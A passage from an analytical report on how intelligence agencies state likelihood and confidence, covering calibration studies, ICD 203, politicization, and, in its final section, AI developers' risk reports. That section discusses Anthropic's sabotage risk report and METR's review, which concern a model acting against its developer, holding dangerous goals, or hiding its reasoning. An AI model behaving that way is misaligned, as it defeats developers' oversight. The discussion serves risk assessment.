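Most of the analysts' remaining miscalibration was underconfidence. The correction that best fitted their record would have moved forecasts of 75 percent to about 90. They were more underconfident on harder questions and on questions that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes attribute this to caution, because analysts must defend their judgments to managers and skeptical officials. The analysts' caution had limits, though, since they made few forecasts between 40 and 60 percent.

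Excluding some forecasts could have made the analysts look more accurate than they were. About 16 percent of their forecasts had no number because the wording ("could", "might") was too vague, and about 20 percent of the numbered forecasts had no clear outcome. When Mandel and Barnes counted every missing number as 50 percent, the Brier score rose only to 0.097. It rose to 0.090 when they gave the unclear outcomes partial credit.

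Another worry is that the questions were easy, since most countries don't start a war in any given six months. Expert coders therefore rated the difficulty of each forecast. The analysts gave a randomly chosen event that happened a higher probability than a randomly chosen one that didn't about 97 percent of the time for easy forecasts and 91 percent for hard ones. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) extends the work to 2,013 forecasts expressed in words, which the researchers translated into numbers. They again found good calibration with some underconfidence, and no sign that easy topics explained the analysts' skill.

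Mandel and Barnes also showed that an agency could correct such a bias after the fact. A simple conversion table would have cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and observed rates from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. But they tested the table on the same forecasts they had fitted it to. The table also turned 90 percent into 100, which would leave an analyst no way to signal that an event might not happen. They advise other agencies to study their own forecasts before copying the table.

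The Canadian scale also had no value between zero and 10 percent. The record is good evidence that analysts can distinguish a 25 percent chance from a 75 percent chance, but it provides no evidence on whether they can distinguish a 1 percent chance from a 0.1 percent chance.

### American estimates scored from their words

Analysts did not attach numerical probabilities to most American estimates, so researchers have to assign them. The political scientist Nicholas Miller scored the National Intelligence Estimates about which countries would seek nuclear weapons that Sherman Kent's Board produced between 1957 and 1966. According to the *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* (Miller, 2022), 199 judgments were clear enough to test, and he left out another 54 that used words such as "could" or "possibly". He gave nearly all of the 199 a probability of 0, 20, 75, 95 or 100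 percent, then checked these against an existing academic list of countries that had pursued nuclear weapons.

| Probability Miller assigned | Came true, 1957–58 | Came true, 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 35% of 17 | 76% of 33 |
| 95% | 80% of 5 | 82% of 11 |
| 100% | 43% of 14 | 94% of 31 |

In the 1950s, the agencies were right about half the time. Most of their errors were false alarms, such as repeated warnings that Canada, Sweden or Belgium would pursue nuclear weapons. From 1960 on, they were right 87 percent of the time. They still made some confident mistakes. Of the 35 developments that, by Miller's scoring, they gave no chance, 3 occurred.

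Miller credits the improvement to learning from the early failures, and he checked several other explanations. Staff turnover doesn't seem to explain it, at least at the top, because 8 of the 13 Board members from 1957 were still serving in both 1958 and 1960, when accuracy jumped. American spy satellites began work in 1959 but mostly photographed countries other than those where the estimates improved. The share of vague judgments didn't rise, so the agencies weren't improving their record by avoiding definite judgments.

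The 100 percent judgments were presumably flat statements with no probability word, and an analyst who wrote that a country "will" do something may have meant only that it was very likely. The 199 judgments cover only 34 countries and one European grouping, with 20 judgments each on West Germany and Japan. The estimates usually looked ten years ahead, so a single outcome could make several judgments about the same country all right or all wrong. Deciding whether a government "pursued" a weapon is harder than checking whether a border closed, but when Miller switched to a different scholar's list, the pattern hardly changed.

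Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, drew 99 questions from 41 reports that American agencies had issued between October 2012 and May 2014. Five experienced analysts read the reports and wrote down the probability that each report seemed to imply for each question. No question had more than four readers, and 16 had only one. The researchers also posted the questions on a prediction market inside the agencies, where staff trade points on whether an event will happen and the price serves as the group's probability. The market's administrators judged whether each event had happened, mostly from news reports.

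| Probability | Reports: questions | Reports: came true | Market: questions | Market: came true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 19 | 21% | 33 | 3% |
| 20–40% | 29 | 3% | 35 | 11% |
| 40–60% | 22 | 9% | 10 | 30% |
| 60–80% | 24 | 33% | 15 | 27% |
| 80–100% | 5 | 60% | 6 | 100% |

Only 18 of the 99 events happened. With each band read as its midpoint, the reports' forecasts averaged about 43 percent and the market's about 35 percent. Someone who knew the overall rate in advance and answered 18 percent to every question would have had a Brier score of 0.149. By the same rough method, the reports score about 0.22 and the market about 0.14, so the market did only slightly better than that constant answer and the reports did worse.

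Stastny and Lehner conclude that the market was more accurate than the reports, with an average error of 30 percentage points compared with 42. Traders had seen later news, but that explains little of the gap, because the reports' error fell only to 39 points when the readers took recent events into account.

The readers are a bigger problem. On 22 of the 83 questions with two or more readers, their interpretations of the same report differed by at least 50 points. Readers also had to give their own forecast before opening a report, which could easily have influenced how they interpreted it. Their own forecasts were, on average, more accurate than the probabilities they attributed to the reports. The study's results therefore reflect both the analysts' accuracy and the readers' guesses about what the analysts meant.

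This kind of misreading can make good forecasts look overconfident. Suppose analysts mean 70 percent and are right 70 percent of the time, but half their readers think they mean 90 percent and half think they mean 50 percent. The forecasts recorded as 90 percent will then come true only 70 percent of the time. But random misreading would not raise the average from 18 percent to 43 percent, and the market's forecasts, which did not depend on the readers, were also too high.

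The choice of questions may explain more. In an invented example, the researchers turn a warning that two groups might clash, "leading to widespread fighting", into the question of whether a clash will kill at least 100 people in a week, with at least 10 dead on each side. Analysts could be right about the fighting and still be scored as wrong because the deaths fell short of a threshold they hadn't written. The office that produced each report could edit the question beforehand, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

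In 37 cases, readers moved their own estimate away from a report's conclusion after reading it, and in 32 of those the new estimate was more accurate. The sample is small, but it suggests that a report's reasoning can help a reader who rejects its conclusion. This is a reason to explain the basis of a judgment as well as label it.

### What officials think before anyone checks

The largest set of scored judgments comes from surveys in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025), which collected 63,130 assessments from 1,894 military and civilian officials at four defense colleges in Canada, the United States, Italy and Norway. The officials came from more than forty NATO allies and partner countries. Each estimated the probability that each of thirty to forty statements was true, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Most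 of the statements concerned present facts, so Friedman could score the estimates immediately.

The officials were far too certain. Statements they rated 90 percent likely to be true were true 58 percent of the time. When they answered zero or 100 percent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have received by answering 50 percent to everything. Making every answer less certain would have improved the scores of 96 percent of them.

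Statements that officials thought more probable were true more often, but the officials' overconfidence canceled out the benefit of this knowledge. They were still overconfident when they expressed probabilities in words. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 percent of the time, while those they called a "remote chance" were true only 12 percent of the time.

That difference suggests that people tend to believe whatever statement they are asked about. Friedman tested this by asking some officials how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to about 100 percent. Across 280 such questions, they added up to 110 percent. An analyst who is asked only whether Northland will close its border may therefore give closure a higher probability than an analyst who must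 divide 100 percent among closure, partial closure and no change.

A short warning made officials' estimates more accurate. Friedman randomly chose some officials to read that earlier groups had been overconfident and see a graph of the results, which took them two minutes on average. Their Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who got no warning (lower is better). Almost all of the improvement came from giving less extreme answers. This is a good improvement for two minutes of reading, but the warned officials still did worse than someone who answered 50 percent every time. Nobody took a second survey, so the study can't show whether the effect lasts.

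Friedman describes these results as a measure of intuition. The officials answered quickly and alone, without looking anything up, and many of them were not intelligence analysts. For a finished estimate, analysts consult sources, and colleagues and managers review the draft. Intuition still matters, because first impressions tend to anchor later judgments and because officials often have to act before an estimate exists.

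Friedman suggests that the Canadian result may fit with this one if organizations restrain their members' natural overconfidence, sometimes too much. That is plausible, but the two studies differ in more than the review process. The Canadian analysts were specialists forecasting events in their own regions, while the survey asked officials about subjects from all over the world. Hard questions usually make people more overconfident, so some of the difference may come from the questions. A better test would compare analysts' quick guesses with their later, reviewed forecasts on the same questions.

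### What coarse bands cost

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the Cuban exiles had about a 30 percent chance of toppling Castro. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good. An agreed table of probability bands might have prevented this misunderstanding. But a band also hides the differences between the probabilities within it, and *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) measured how much accuracy is lost as a result.

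Take a forecaster who says 90 percent and is right nine times out of ten. The average Brier score on such forecasts is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9², or 0.09. Now suppose that the forecaster may only use a band and the reader takes its midpoint. For a well-calibrated forecast p rounded to r, the expected score becomes

p × (1 − p) + (p − r)²

so the added error is the square of the distance rounded. The table applies this to forecasts of 90 percent and of 1 percent.

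| Bands | 90% becomes | Score | 1% becomes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no rounding | 90% | 0.0900 | 1% | 0.0099 |
| seven ICD 203 bands | 87.5% | 0.0906 | 3% | 0.0103 |
| three equal bands | 83.3% | 0.0944 | 16.7% | 0.0344 |
| two equal bands | 75% | 0.1125 | 25% | 0.0675 |

Rounding to three bands makes the score 5 percent worse for the 90 percent forecast, but more than three times as bad for the 1 percent forecast.

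Friedman and colleagues did the same with 888,328 real forecasts from a tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The 1,832 forecasters, all volunteers, gave percentages for questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of a band and compared the scores. They looked separately at the "superforecasters", the top 2 percent each year.

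| Rounded to | Average loss, all forecasters | Average loss, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| seven ICD 203 bands | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| three equal bands | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| two equal bands | 31.4% | 562.0% |

The two-band case represents reports that use only "we judge" or "we assess", from which a reader learns little more than that something is probably true. The three-band case represents reports that use high, moderate and low confidence in place of a likelihood. For instance, the agencies' January 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 American election included a table of probability words, but none of them appeared in the key judgments. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence".

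Friedman and colleagues emphasize that every kind of rounding lost information, but the average loss for the official American bands was under 1 percent. That is a small loss to accept if words make analysts more willing to commit themselves. ODNI's narrow end bands seem to have helped, because superforecasters' losses were over six times as large with seven equal bands. Those losses look enormous partly because the superforecasters' original scores were so low that a small added error multiplied them.

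Precise probabilities near zero helped mainly the people who were already good at forecasting. When the researchers rounded forecasts below about 14 percent to a single value, superforecasters' scores on those forecasts worsened by 86 percent on average. Across all forecasters, scores worsened by 3.4 percent on average, but the median score improved slightly, presumably because rounding made some reckless forecasts near zero less extreme. A developer who wants to put the risk from a model at 1 percent instead of calling it "remote" would need forecasters with a proven record for the extra precision to mean much.

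These losses assume that the reader knows the bands and takes the midpoint. Many readers never look at the table, so misunderstanding adds to the losses. But the forecasters always gave numbers, and people who choose a word from the start may think differently. The average forecast came only 76 days before its question closed, so the results may not hold for judgments about events years away.

### Do confidence ratings predict anything?

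There is much less evidence on confidence ratings than on likelihood statements, which several studies have tested with conflicting results. None of these studies sorted judgments into high, moderate and low confidence and then checked which came true more often or changed less. Mandel and Barnes scored only the probabilities. The estimates in Miller's study date from long before the agencies defined the ratings. Stastny and Lehner had reports that could have included confidence levels, but they treated "moderate confidence" in their invented example as a statement about how likely the violence was.

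Confidence ratings are hard to check by counting how often high-confidence judgments come true. Suppose analysts call 200 events "likely", 100 with high confidence and 100 with low. If confidence is separate from likelihood, about two thirds of the events in each group should happen. If 80 of the high-confidence events happened but only 50 of the low-confidence ones, the low-confidence events happened too rarely to be called "likely", and the analysts should have lowered those estimates instead of marking them low confidence. The ratings would still have been useful to readers, but as information about likelihood.

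If the ratings fit the British definition, low-confidence estimates should change more than higher-confidence ones as new evidence comes in.

The nearest evidence comes from a study by Gideon Manger and Sanne van der Weide of assessments that Dutch military analysts wrote during their qualification training. According to the editor's summary in the *Journal of European and American Intelligence Studies* (2025), more rigorous assessments were more often right, though rigor had a weaker link with the precision of the stated probabilities. Analysts who answered "50–50" tended to be less rigorous. Analytical rigor is one of the three criteria for the British confidence rating, so this mildly supports the idea that forecasts with a sounder basis tend to be more accurate. But the analysts were trainees, and a rigor score is not a confidence rating chosen before the outcome is known.

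The Canadian record similarly suggests that expertise, which analysts may consider when they rate their confidence, goes with better forecasts. Senior analysts were somewhat better than junior ones at distinguishing events that happened from events that didn't. But in Friedman's surveys, the people who gave the most extreme probabilities were the least accurate overall, so a confidence rating based on how sure an analyst feels could be higher for less accurate estimates.

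Agencies could run the missing test themselves if they kept the data. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organizations don't track their accuracy, so they don't know how good their forecasts are or which way they err. Some obstacles are practical, since analysts rarely put numbers on their forecasts and nobody routinely records what happened. But Friedman writes that American agencies have also traditionally resisted proposals to collect accuracy data systematically, because they say it could expose analysts to excessive criticism.

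That fear has some basis, because even well-calibrated analysts will see many "likely" events fail to happen, and a hostile politician could list them as failures. But outsiders already judge the agencies by their most famous mistakes, such as the Iraq estimate, and a full record would at least include the judgments that were right. The Canadian analysts kept such a record, and it showed that they had been underconfident.

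## Testimony and audits: how the labels are used inside agencies

Intelligence agencies seldom score their forecasts, but they do check whether analysts follow the rules for writing them. ODNI surveys the workforce, evaluators grade finished reports against ICD 203, and a few insiders have described how analysts work in practice. Most of this evidence shows broad support for the standard as a whole, but few people favor the confidence ratings.

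### "Moderate" as the default

In the 2019 paper that ODNI later released, researchers at National Intelligence University also asked whether analysts should use confidence levels at all. The agencies still had no agreed criteria for the three levels, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" for most products.

The researchers don't say how often this happened, but analysts probably favor "moderate" because a manager may ask why the agency is publishing a judgment rated "low," and a "high" rating looks bad if the judgment turns out to be wrong. If analysts rate nine judgments in ten as moderate, an official learns almost nothing from the rating about any one of them.

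Readers had trouble too. In an internal discussion in 2012 or 2013, one analyst suggested that the agencies were using one scale for ideas that "require at least two scales". The confusion continued after ODNI separated the two in 2015. The National Intelligence Council hired a contractor to help clarify what confidence levels meant, an interagency group looked for better ways to convey uncertainty, and several agencies issued new guidance, some of it as late as December 2018.

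The researchers take these revisions as a sign that the agencies were still confused. The revisions don't prove that the idea is unsound, because agencies might also keep revising a sound rule that analysts ignore. A more serious charge is that none of the revisions had shown that the ratings accurately describe how uncertain a judgment is. Studies of forecasting accuracy haven't shown this either.

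The researchers offer four options. The first, "reinforce", would keep the three levels and give every agency the same definitions. Specialists from across the agencies would help write them, and the new rules would be tested before adoption, with a real possibility of dropping them if they failed. But this option assumes the underlying idea is sound, and the researchers suspect it isn't.

The "refine" option would rebuild the idea of confidence levels. The current definition of confidence may leave out an important part of certainty, or the three levels may be unable to show when certainty has changed significantly. The researchers also suggest that the agencies may have borrowed a tool from statistics without the calculations that made it work. Pollsters calculate a margin of error using a formula and the number of people surveyed, but analysts have no formula for "moderate" confidence.

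The other two options are to replace confidence levels with another measure and to do nothing. One possible replacement is Friedman and Zeckhauser's proposal to state how far an estimate might move within a given time. So far, the agencies have come closest to doing nothing, at least in their shared directive. The paper also quotes a suggestion that analysts work out on which subjects they can usefully express degrees of confidence.

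Irwin and Mandel compared the confidence standards of intelligence organizations in several allied countries and found that the organizations told analysts to consider different factors and gave little guidance on combining them into one rating. So an official who reads a British and an American report, both marked "moderate", can't assume that the two agencies would rate the same evidence the same way.

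### One analyst's account of the probability table

Working analysts may pay little attention to the ICD 203 framework. The former analyst who proposed four probability bands in The Cipher Brief recalls writing and editing thousands of assessments, of which "a tiny percentage" used it. Analysts often wrote "likely" and "unlikely" without giving percentages. Much of the best work went to customers in emails and phone calls, where a seven-band table was rarely useful.

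This is one person's memory, and that person wants to replace the table. It's also unclear what counts as using the framework. "Likely" and "unlikely" are official terms, so a reader or auditor can't tell from the text whether an analyst wrote "likely" out of habit or after checking that the chance is between 55 and 80 percent.

The writer's own wording suggests that they haven't absorbed the table. The writer recalls debates about whether something was "likely" or "very likely" and says it would have been enough for the customer to know that it was "likely, and more than probable". In ICD 203, "likely" and "probable" mean the same thing. If someone who has edited thousands of assessments ranks one above the other, many customers probably do too.

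The proposed replacement would also revive an old problem by using "possible" for a chance of 30 to 50 percent, although Kent wanted to reserve that word for events whose odds nobody could estimate. The writer deliberately did not show the draft to any current or former analysts and offers it only as a starting point. Still, the main argument for it is reasonable. Analysts may commit to a judgment more often if they find the scale easy to use, and a coarse estimate is better than none.

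### What analysts report in surveys

Surveys give a more favorable picture of the standard. Mandel, Hendriks and Irwin (2022), in *Policy for promoting analytic rigor in intelligence*, asked 108 intelligence professionals how strongly they endorsed each part of ICD 203 and how well they thought their organizations complied. The professionals strongly endorsed every part and believed compliance was high. They cared more about the aims of intelligence than about the means of achieving them.

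This doesn't necessarily contradict the former analyst. Most of the nine tradecraft standards don't concern the probability table, so an organization could follow most of them and ignore the table. The professionals were also judging their own employers from memory, and no one checked their answers against finished reports.

In ODNI's 2022 survey of analysts, their managers and support staff across the agencies, 18 percent of respondents said they had experienced distortion or suppression of analysis in violation of ICD 203 in the past year. More than a third of these, or about one in fifteen of all respondents, said it happened at least monthly. But 87 percent felt empowered to uphold the standard, and 83 percent said their organization encouraged people to raise concerns about it.

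Respondents also rated how well the President's Daily Brief, the classified summary prepared for the president, upheld the standard. About 64 percent of those with relevant experience called it satisfactory, 29 percent mixed and 7 percent unsatisfactory. The less satisfied groups most often named pressure to reach consensus, including by suppressing alternatives or dissent, as the main problem (24 percent). Another 15 percent named distortion because of who the customer was.

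Pressure for consensus may be one reason "moderate" is so common. Analysts who disagree about the strength of the evidence can settle on the middle rating without resolving their disagreement, much as Kent's Board settled on "serious possibility". But the survey didn't ask about confidence ratings, so this is only a guess. The survey's results also depend on who chose to answer. At the Office of Naval Intelligence, for example, 125 of 1,007 people did.

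The most popular way to improve compliance was training in the standards, which 23 percent chose, followed by consistent and transparent review of products, at 20 percent. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2023 has since required all intelligence analysts to receive this training every year, according to the Department of the Air Force's *DAFMAN 14-401*.

### Do evaluators agree?

ODNI's evaluators grade finished products with a rating scale that isn't public. Van Gelder, whose research group has used the scale, describes it in detail. The scale fills 26 pages, and evaluators rate most of the nine standards from poor (0) to excellent (3). Two evaluators discuss each product and agree on its grades, and a third checks their work.

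The levels for accuracy are instead "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned". These names suggest that evaluators grade how plainly analysts commit to a judgment, so a product could rate well on accuracy even if its judgments turn out to be wrong.

In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues tested whether people who use the scale reach similar grades. Agreement was poor when individuals rated products alone, but reasonable when the researchers combined the ratings of three people who had worked independently. ODNI's method also involves three people, but the first two talk before they decide, so the result may not apply to it. Van Gelder, from the same research group as Marcoci, sees grounds for "cautious optimism" but says outsiders don't know how reliable the scale is for real intelligence products.

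Analysts probably face a similar difficulty when they choose a confidence rating, because they too have to turn several broad criteria into one word, often with less guidance than the evaluators get. Asking three analysts to rate the evidence separately and combining their answers might make the rating more consistent, though the study didn't test this.

The raters in *Better Together* also said the scale encouraged box-ticking. A tired rater could look for signs of compliance instead of quality. With the standard on uncertainty, for example, confirming that a product says "we have moderate confidence, because..." is much easier than judging whether the reason justifies "moderate".

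Total scores would hide such weaknesses. Eight of the nine standards are worth up to three points each, for a maximum of 24. A product that was poor at expressing uncertainty but excellent on everything else would still get 21. Van Gelder doesn't know whether ODNI adds up the grades but would be surprised if nobody did. He discusses a stricter rule, under which a product would count as excellent overall only if its reasoning was excellent and everything else was at least good.

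His group also compared grades from the scale with assessments its own experts had made by a different method, and found that they broadly agreed. This is mildly encouraging, but the researchers were using their own colleagues' judgments as the measure of quality.

### The origin of COVID-19

Many people saw the agencies' confidence levels during the debate over where COVID-19 came from. In a summary published in August 2021, the National Intelligence Council and four agencies judged, with low confidence, that the virus had most likely reached people naturally from an animal. The FBI, which the summary didn't name, thought a laboratory incident most likely, with moderate confidence. Analysts at three other agencies couldn't reach a conclusion. Two agencies that had been undecided later favored a laboratory origin with low confidence, the Energy Department in 2023 and the CIA in January 2025.

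ODNI's directive forbids stating confidence and likelihood in the same sentence. Its published summary on the origins of COVID-19 broke that rule by stating that the agencies "assess with low confidence" that the first infection was "most likely" natural. The CIA also combined the two in 2025, ten years after the directive had forbidden it.

News reports treated the label differently. The *Wall Street Journal*, which broke the story about the Energy Department, called a lab leak the most likely origin in its headline and mentioned the low confidence only in the article. The Associated Press put the rating in its headline on the CIA's conclusion, saying that the agency had low confidence in its own finding. People who read only the headlines could think that the question was nearly settled in the first case, or that the CIA doubted its own conclusion in the second. The Associated Press article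 explained that the rating suggested deficient, inconclusive or contradictory evidence, which is close to the official meaning.

The agencies gave no probability bands, so reporters had little information about how far apart their views were. "Most likely" means only that an agency considers one explanation more probable than any other. Suppose one agency put the chance of a laboratory origin at 45 percent, another at 55 and a third at 90. A public count of which agencies favored which theory would put the first two on opposite sides, though they differ by only 10 points, and the second and third on the same side, though they differ by 35.

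The case provides little evidence about whether low-confidence judgments are the ones that change, because the agencies known to have shifted had been undecided and so had no earlier judgment to revise.

### High and moderate confidence in 2017

In the January 2017 assessment of Russian election interference, the CIA and the FBI had high confidence that Putin had tried to help Trump win, but the National Security Agency (NSA) had only moderate confidence. An annex defined the ratings much as the 2005 text box had, but it added that high confidence is generally based on multiple sources.

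By those definitions, the agencies agreed on the conclusion but disagreed about the evidence. The NSA's director, Michael Rogers, told the Senate a few months later that this judgment lacked the level of sourcing behind the others. But the judgment had no likelihood term, so a reader could easily have thought that the NSA considered Russian help for Trump less probable.

Two later reviews disagreed about the ratings. The bipartisan Senate Intelligence Committee found that the difference between the agencies was reasonable and had been openly debated. In 2025, a CIA review ordered by its director, John Ratcliffe, concluded that the judgment had not merited high confidence.

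The CIA review also criticized how the agencies had produced the assessment. Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst who worked at the White House under both Joe Biden and Trump, accepts some of this criticism in *What They Want to Hear* (2026), although she is a strong critic of the second Trump administration's treatment of the agencies. The agencies had worked to a compressed schedule, restricted access to information too tightly, and included the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified reports on Trump and Russia, over senior analysts' objections.

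Ratcliffe served a president who had long rejected the 2017 assessment, which is a reason to read the review carefully but doesn't make the review wrong. The definitions couldn't settle the matter because nobody had specified how many sources "multiple" meant or how good they had to be. Readers would have learned more from an explanation of which evidence the NSA trusted less than from the word "moderate". Much of that explanation would probably have had to stay secret, though, which limits how well any agency can justify its ratings in public.

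### What defenders of the standard say

Marchio, who led the rewrite that became the 2015 directive and so is partly judging his own work, believes that its treatment of uncertainty has served readers well. He doesn't claim that the labels are enough, and thinks it matters most that analysts identify the basis for a judgment and what remains uncertain. He quotes a 1967 warning by Keith Clark, who headed the CIA's estimates staff, that admitting ignorance may annoy a reader but "it is better to annoy than to con him".

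The strongest practical argument for the standard is that it makes analysts commit to a judgment. An analyst who writes that Northland "might" close its border can't be wrong, and the official with the convoys learns nothing. To choose between "unlikely" and "likely", the analyst has to decide which side of even odds the evidence supports. The writer in The Cipher Brief recalls a senior manager who insisted that analysts make a call but banned "hammer judgments" such as "leader x will win the election". Probability words let analysts make a call without claiming certainty.

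Curlee also argues that analysts deliver unwelcome judgments because the standards require them to and the system protects their careers, rather than out of the individual courage people imagine. An analyst who tells an angry official that a favored plan will probably fail can point out that the directive requires an honest estimate.

Some defenders also think the standard matters most when time is short. *The Limits of Intuition*, published in War on the Rocks, argues that army units fighting local battles need analytic standards as much as senior headquarters do, because intuition is prone to bias at every level. In *Judgment Under tempo*, Edmondson, an analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, warns that digital systems that reward speed and easy reading can gradually make it harder for analysts to avoid claiming too much, and that the damage rarely shows up as an immediate mistake.

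These arguments rely mostly on experience. Comparing reports written with and without the standard would provide better evidence, but the agencies would have to exempt some analysts from the standard.

### Political pressure in 2026

Zulauf explains in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis* that the 2004 US intelligence reform act requires finished intelligence to be objective and independent of political considerations. The act also provides for an official to hear analysts' complaints about politicization, a job Zulauf once held as ODNI's ombudsman.

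The pressure long predates the current administration. In Baghdad in 2005, a general sat down at Curlee's laptop and deleted a graph showing a rise in attacks, and she printed the altered version for his conversation with the president. The Intercept (2024) cites a study that describes "politicization by omission" in the Obama years, when analysts left subjects out of regular updates because the results might displease their superiors.

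The Intercept also reports that in a 2015 survey, over 65 percent of respondents at Central Command, the American military headquarters for the Middle East, believed that someone had suppressed or distorted their analysis. Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. Mideast intelligence analysts fear* instead describes the figure as the share who called politicization an issue when asked about it. The difference matters because the 2022 version of the survey asked its follow-up questions only of people who had already reported distortion. If the 2015 version did the same, the 65 percent could be a share of a much smaller group. In any case, only 125 people from the command took part, all of them volunteers.

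By 2026, the complaints had become more serious. Outside the Beltway's *CIA Concerns* (2026) quotes a report in *The Atlantic* on the CIA ombudsman's annual survey. People familiar with the results said the number of employees worried that political influence was undermining objectivity had risen significantly since Trump returned to office. The CIA hasn't published the survey, and it isn't clear how many people answered it.

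Those worries may stem from an episode Curlee describes. In early 2025, the White House asked the National Intelligence Council whether Venezuela's government had directed the criminal gang Tren de Aragua to invade the United States. The council concluded that the gang had not come at the government's direction, which undercut the administration's case in court. An aide to Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, pressed the council's acting chair to "rethink" the finding. The chair refused, and Gabbard removed him.

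The administration also fired the head of DIA. Curlee attributes the firing to the agency's assessments of bomb damage in Iran, which contradicted the president. DIA had described its first assessment, in June 2025, as preliminary and low confidence, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cited that rating when he dismissed the assessment. The analysts had disclosed how weak their evidence was, as the standard requires, but this gave officials an easy reason to reject the finding and didn't protect the director from being fired.

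The administration says it is restoring objectivity and ending the political use of intelligence. The CIA gave a similar reason when it retracted or revised 19 finished reports. According to The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, Ratcliffe acted after a presidential advisory board from outside the agencies had reviewed hundreds of products. The CIA posted redacted versions of three reports, and several former officials who read them questioned the grounds for the decision. When a standard covers objectivity as well as uncertainty, a director can invoke it against almost any report, fairly or not.

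In July 2026, the White House published a three-page CIA note claiming that China's Communist Party had decided in 2018 to defeat Trump. Curlee points out that the note had no date, no authoring office, no description of its sources and none of the estimative language that ICD 203 requires. A second CIA note in the same release, about Venezuela, had all of these and was more equivocal. The standard did not stop the White House from publishing the first note, but Curlee and other readers could easily use it to see that something was missing.

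The office responsible for the standard has also lost staff. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* that the acting director of national intelligence had removed roughly 50 career and political staff members in less than a week in June. Myre (2026) reported in *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* that by September, critics were saying Trump was dismantling much of what the agencies had built since the 2001 attacks.

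Curlee notes that ICD 203 binds analysts but not the leaders who suppress their work, and that the director of national intelligence can rewrite it. She wants Congress to put the standards into law, require a written reason for any retraction, keep dissenting views on record, and have the ombudsman report directly to its oversight committees. She admits it's reasonable to doubt that new laws would restrain an administration willing to bend them.

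## How AI safety documents state likelihood and confidence now

No directive like ICD 203 prescribes the words AI developers use for risk, so each company chooses its own. These choices are easiest to study in risk reports, in which a developer argues that its models pose a stated level of risk. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published several since October 2025, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed some of them. Anthropic's main risk rating rose from "very low" to "low" over ten months, for reasons that had as much to do with confidence as with likelihood.

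### "Very low", and three versions of "not negligible"

In a pilot report on its Claude Opus 4 model, Anthropic (2025) assessed "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acting on its own and against its developer's wishes contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic called this risk "very low but not negligible" in the introduction and "very low, but not completely negligible" in the summary. On the web page announcing the report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote "not fully negligible". A risk that is "not completely negligible" sounds less deserving of attention than one that is "not negligible". The three phrases were presumably meant to be equivalent, but ODNI tells its analysts to stick to one row of terms so that readers don't have to guess.

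Anthropic gave no number, explaining that people did not understand the possible routes to sabotage well enough for its staff to agree on a precise probability. That is a good reason not to print "0.3 percent", but a weaker reason not to print a range. If the staff's estimates had run from 0.1 to 2 percent, readers could have learned from a range that nobody thought the probability was as high as 10 percent. Sherman Kent's Board also disagreed about the probability of an attack on Yugoslavia, but its members didn't notice because they had all accepted the same vague phrase.

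The pilot report was better on confidence. In it, Anthropic wrote that it was "reasonably confident" in its overall assessment because many kinds of direct and indirect evidence supported it. It listed the assessment's main supports, such as the model's limited abilities and its similarity to earlier models, and warned that the risk could rise substantially if any one of these supports weakened. This is close to what British analysts have to provide.

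Anthropic mixed the confidence and likelihood scales in its claims about Opus 4's goals. In the summary, it said it was "moderately confident" that the model had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals. Later it listed as a key claim that the model was "unlikely" to have dangerous goals that were stable across interactions. The two claims are nearly the same, but the first gives a confidence level and the second gives a likelihood. A careful reader can combine them into a paired label. Someone who reads only the summary sees a confidence level in place of the odds, which is the problem Wheaton found with "high confidence" in the 2007 Iran estimate.

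"Unlikely" is also a surprising word there, because on the American scale it means a 20 to 45 percent chance. Even a 20 percent chance that a widely used model has stable dangerous goals would alarm most people. Anthropic almost certainly meant a much lower probability, but readers have to infer this from the report's tone.

### How METR graded the pilot

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed the quality of Anthropic's arguments separately from the truth of its conclusions. For each major claim, the reviewers asked whether Anthropic had explained its evidence adequately, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed.

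METR graded information and reasoning as "sufficient", "non-critical" or "critical", and it defined the grades. "Non-critical" means METR found at least one significant issue but doesn't believe it significantly affects the report's key conclusion. "Critical" means METR found an issue so severe that it significantly disagrees with that conclusion.

| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4 | Reasoning | Information | METR's view |
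|---|---|---|---|
| Its contribution to catastrophic risk is very low | non-critical | non-critical | agree |
| It is unreliable at highly complex tasks | sufficient | sufficient | agree |
| It can't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | non-critical | sufficient | mostly agree |
| It is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | non-critical | sufficient | mostly agree |

The columns for reasoning and information closely match two of the criteria for the British confidence rating. But METR was grading Anthropic's work, so its grades describe how well Anthropic made its case, which isn't quite the same as how sure METR was of the answer.

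The top row shows why the separation is useful. METR found significant issues with both the reasoning and the information but still agreed that the risk was very low. It could agree partly because, for that question, it could consider evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of Claude models.
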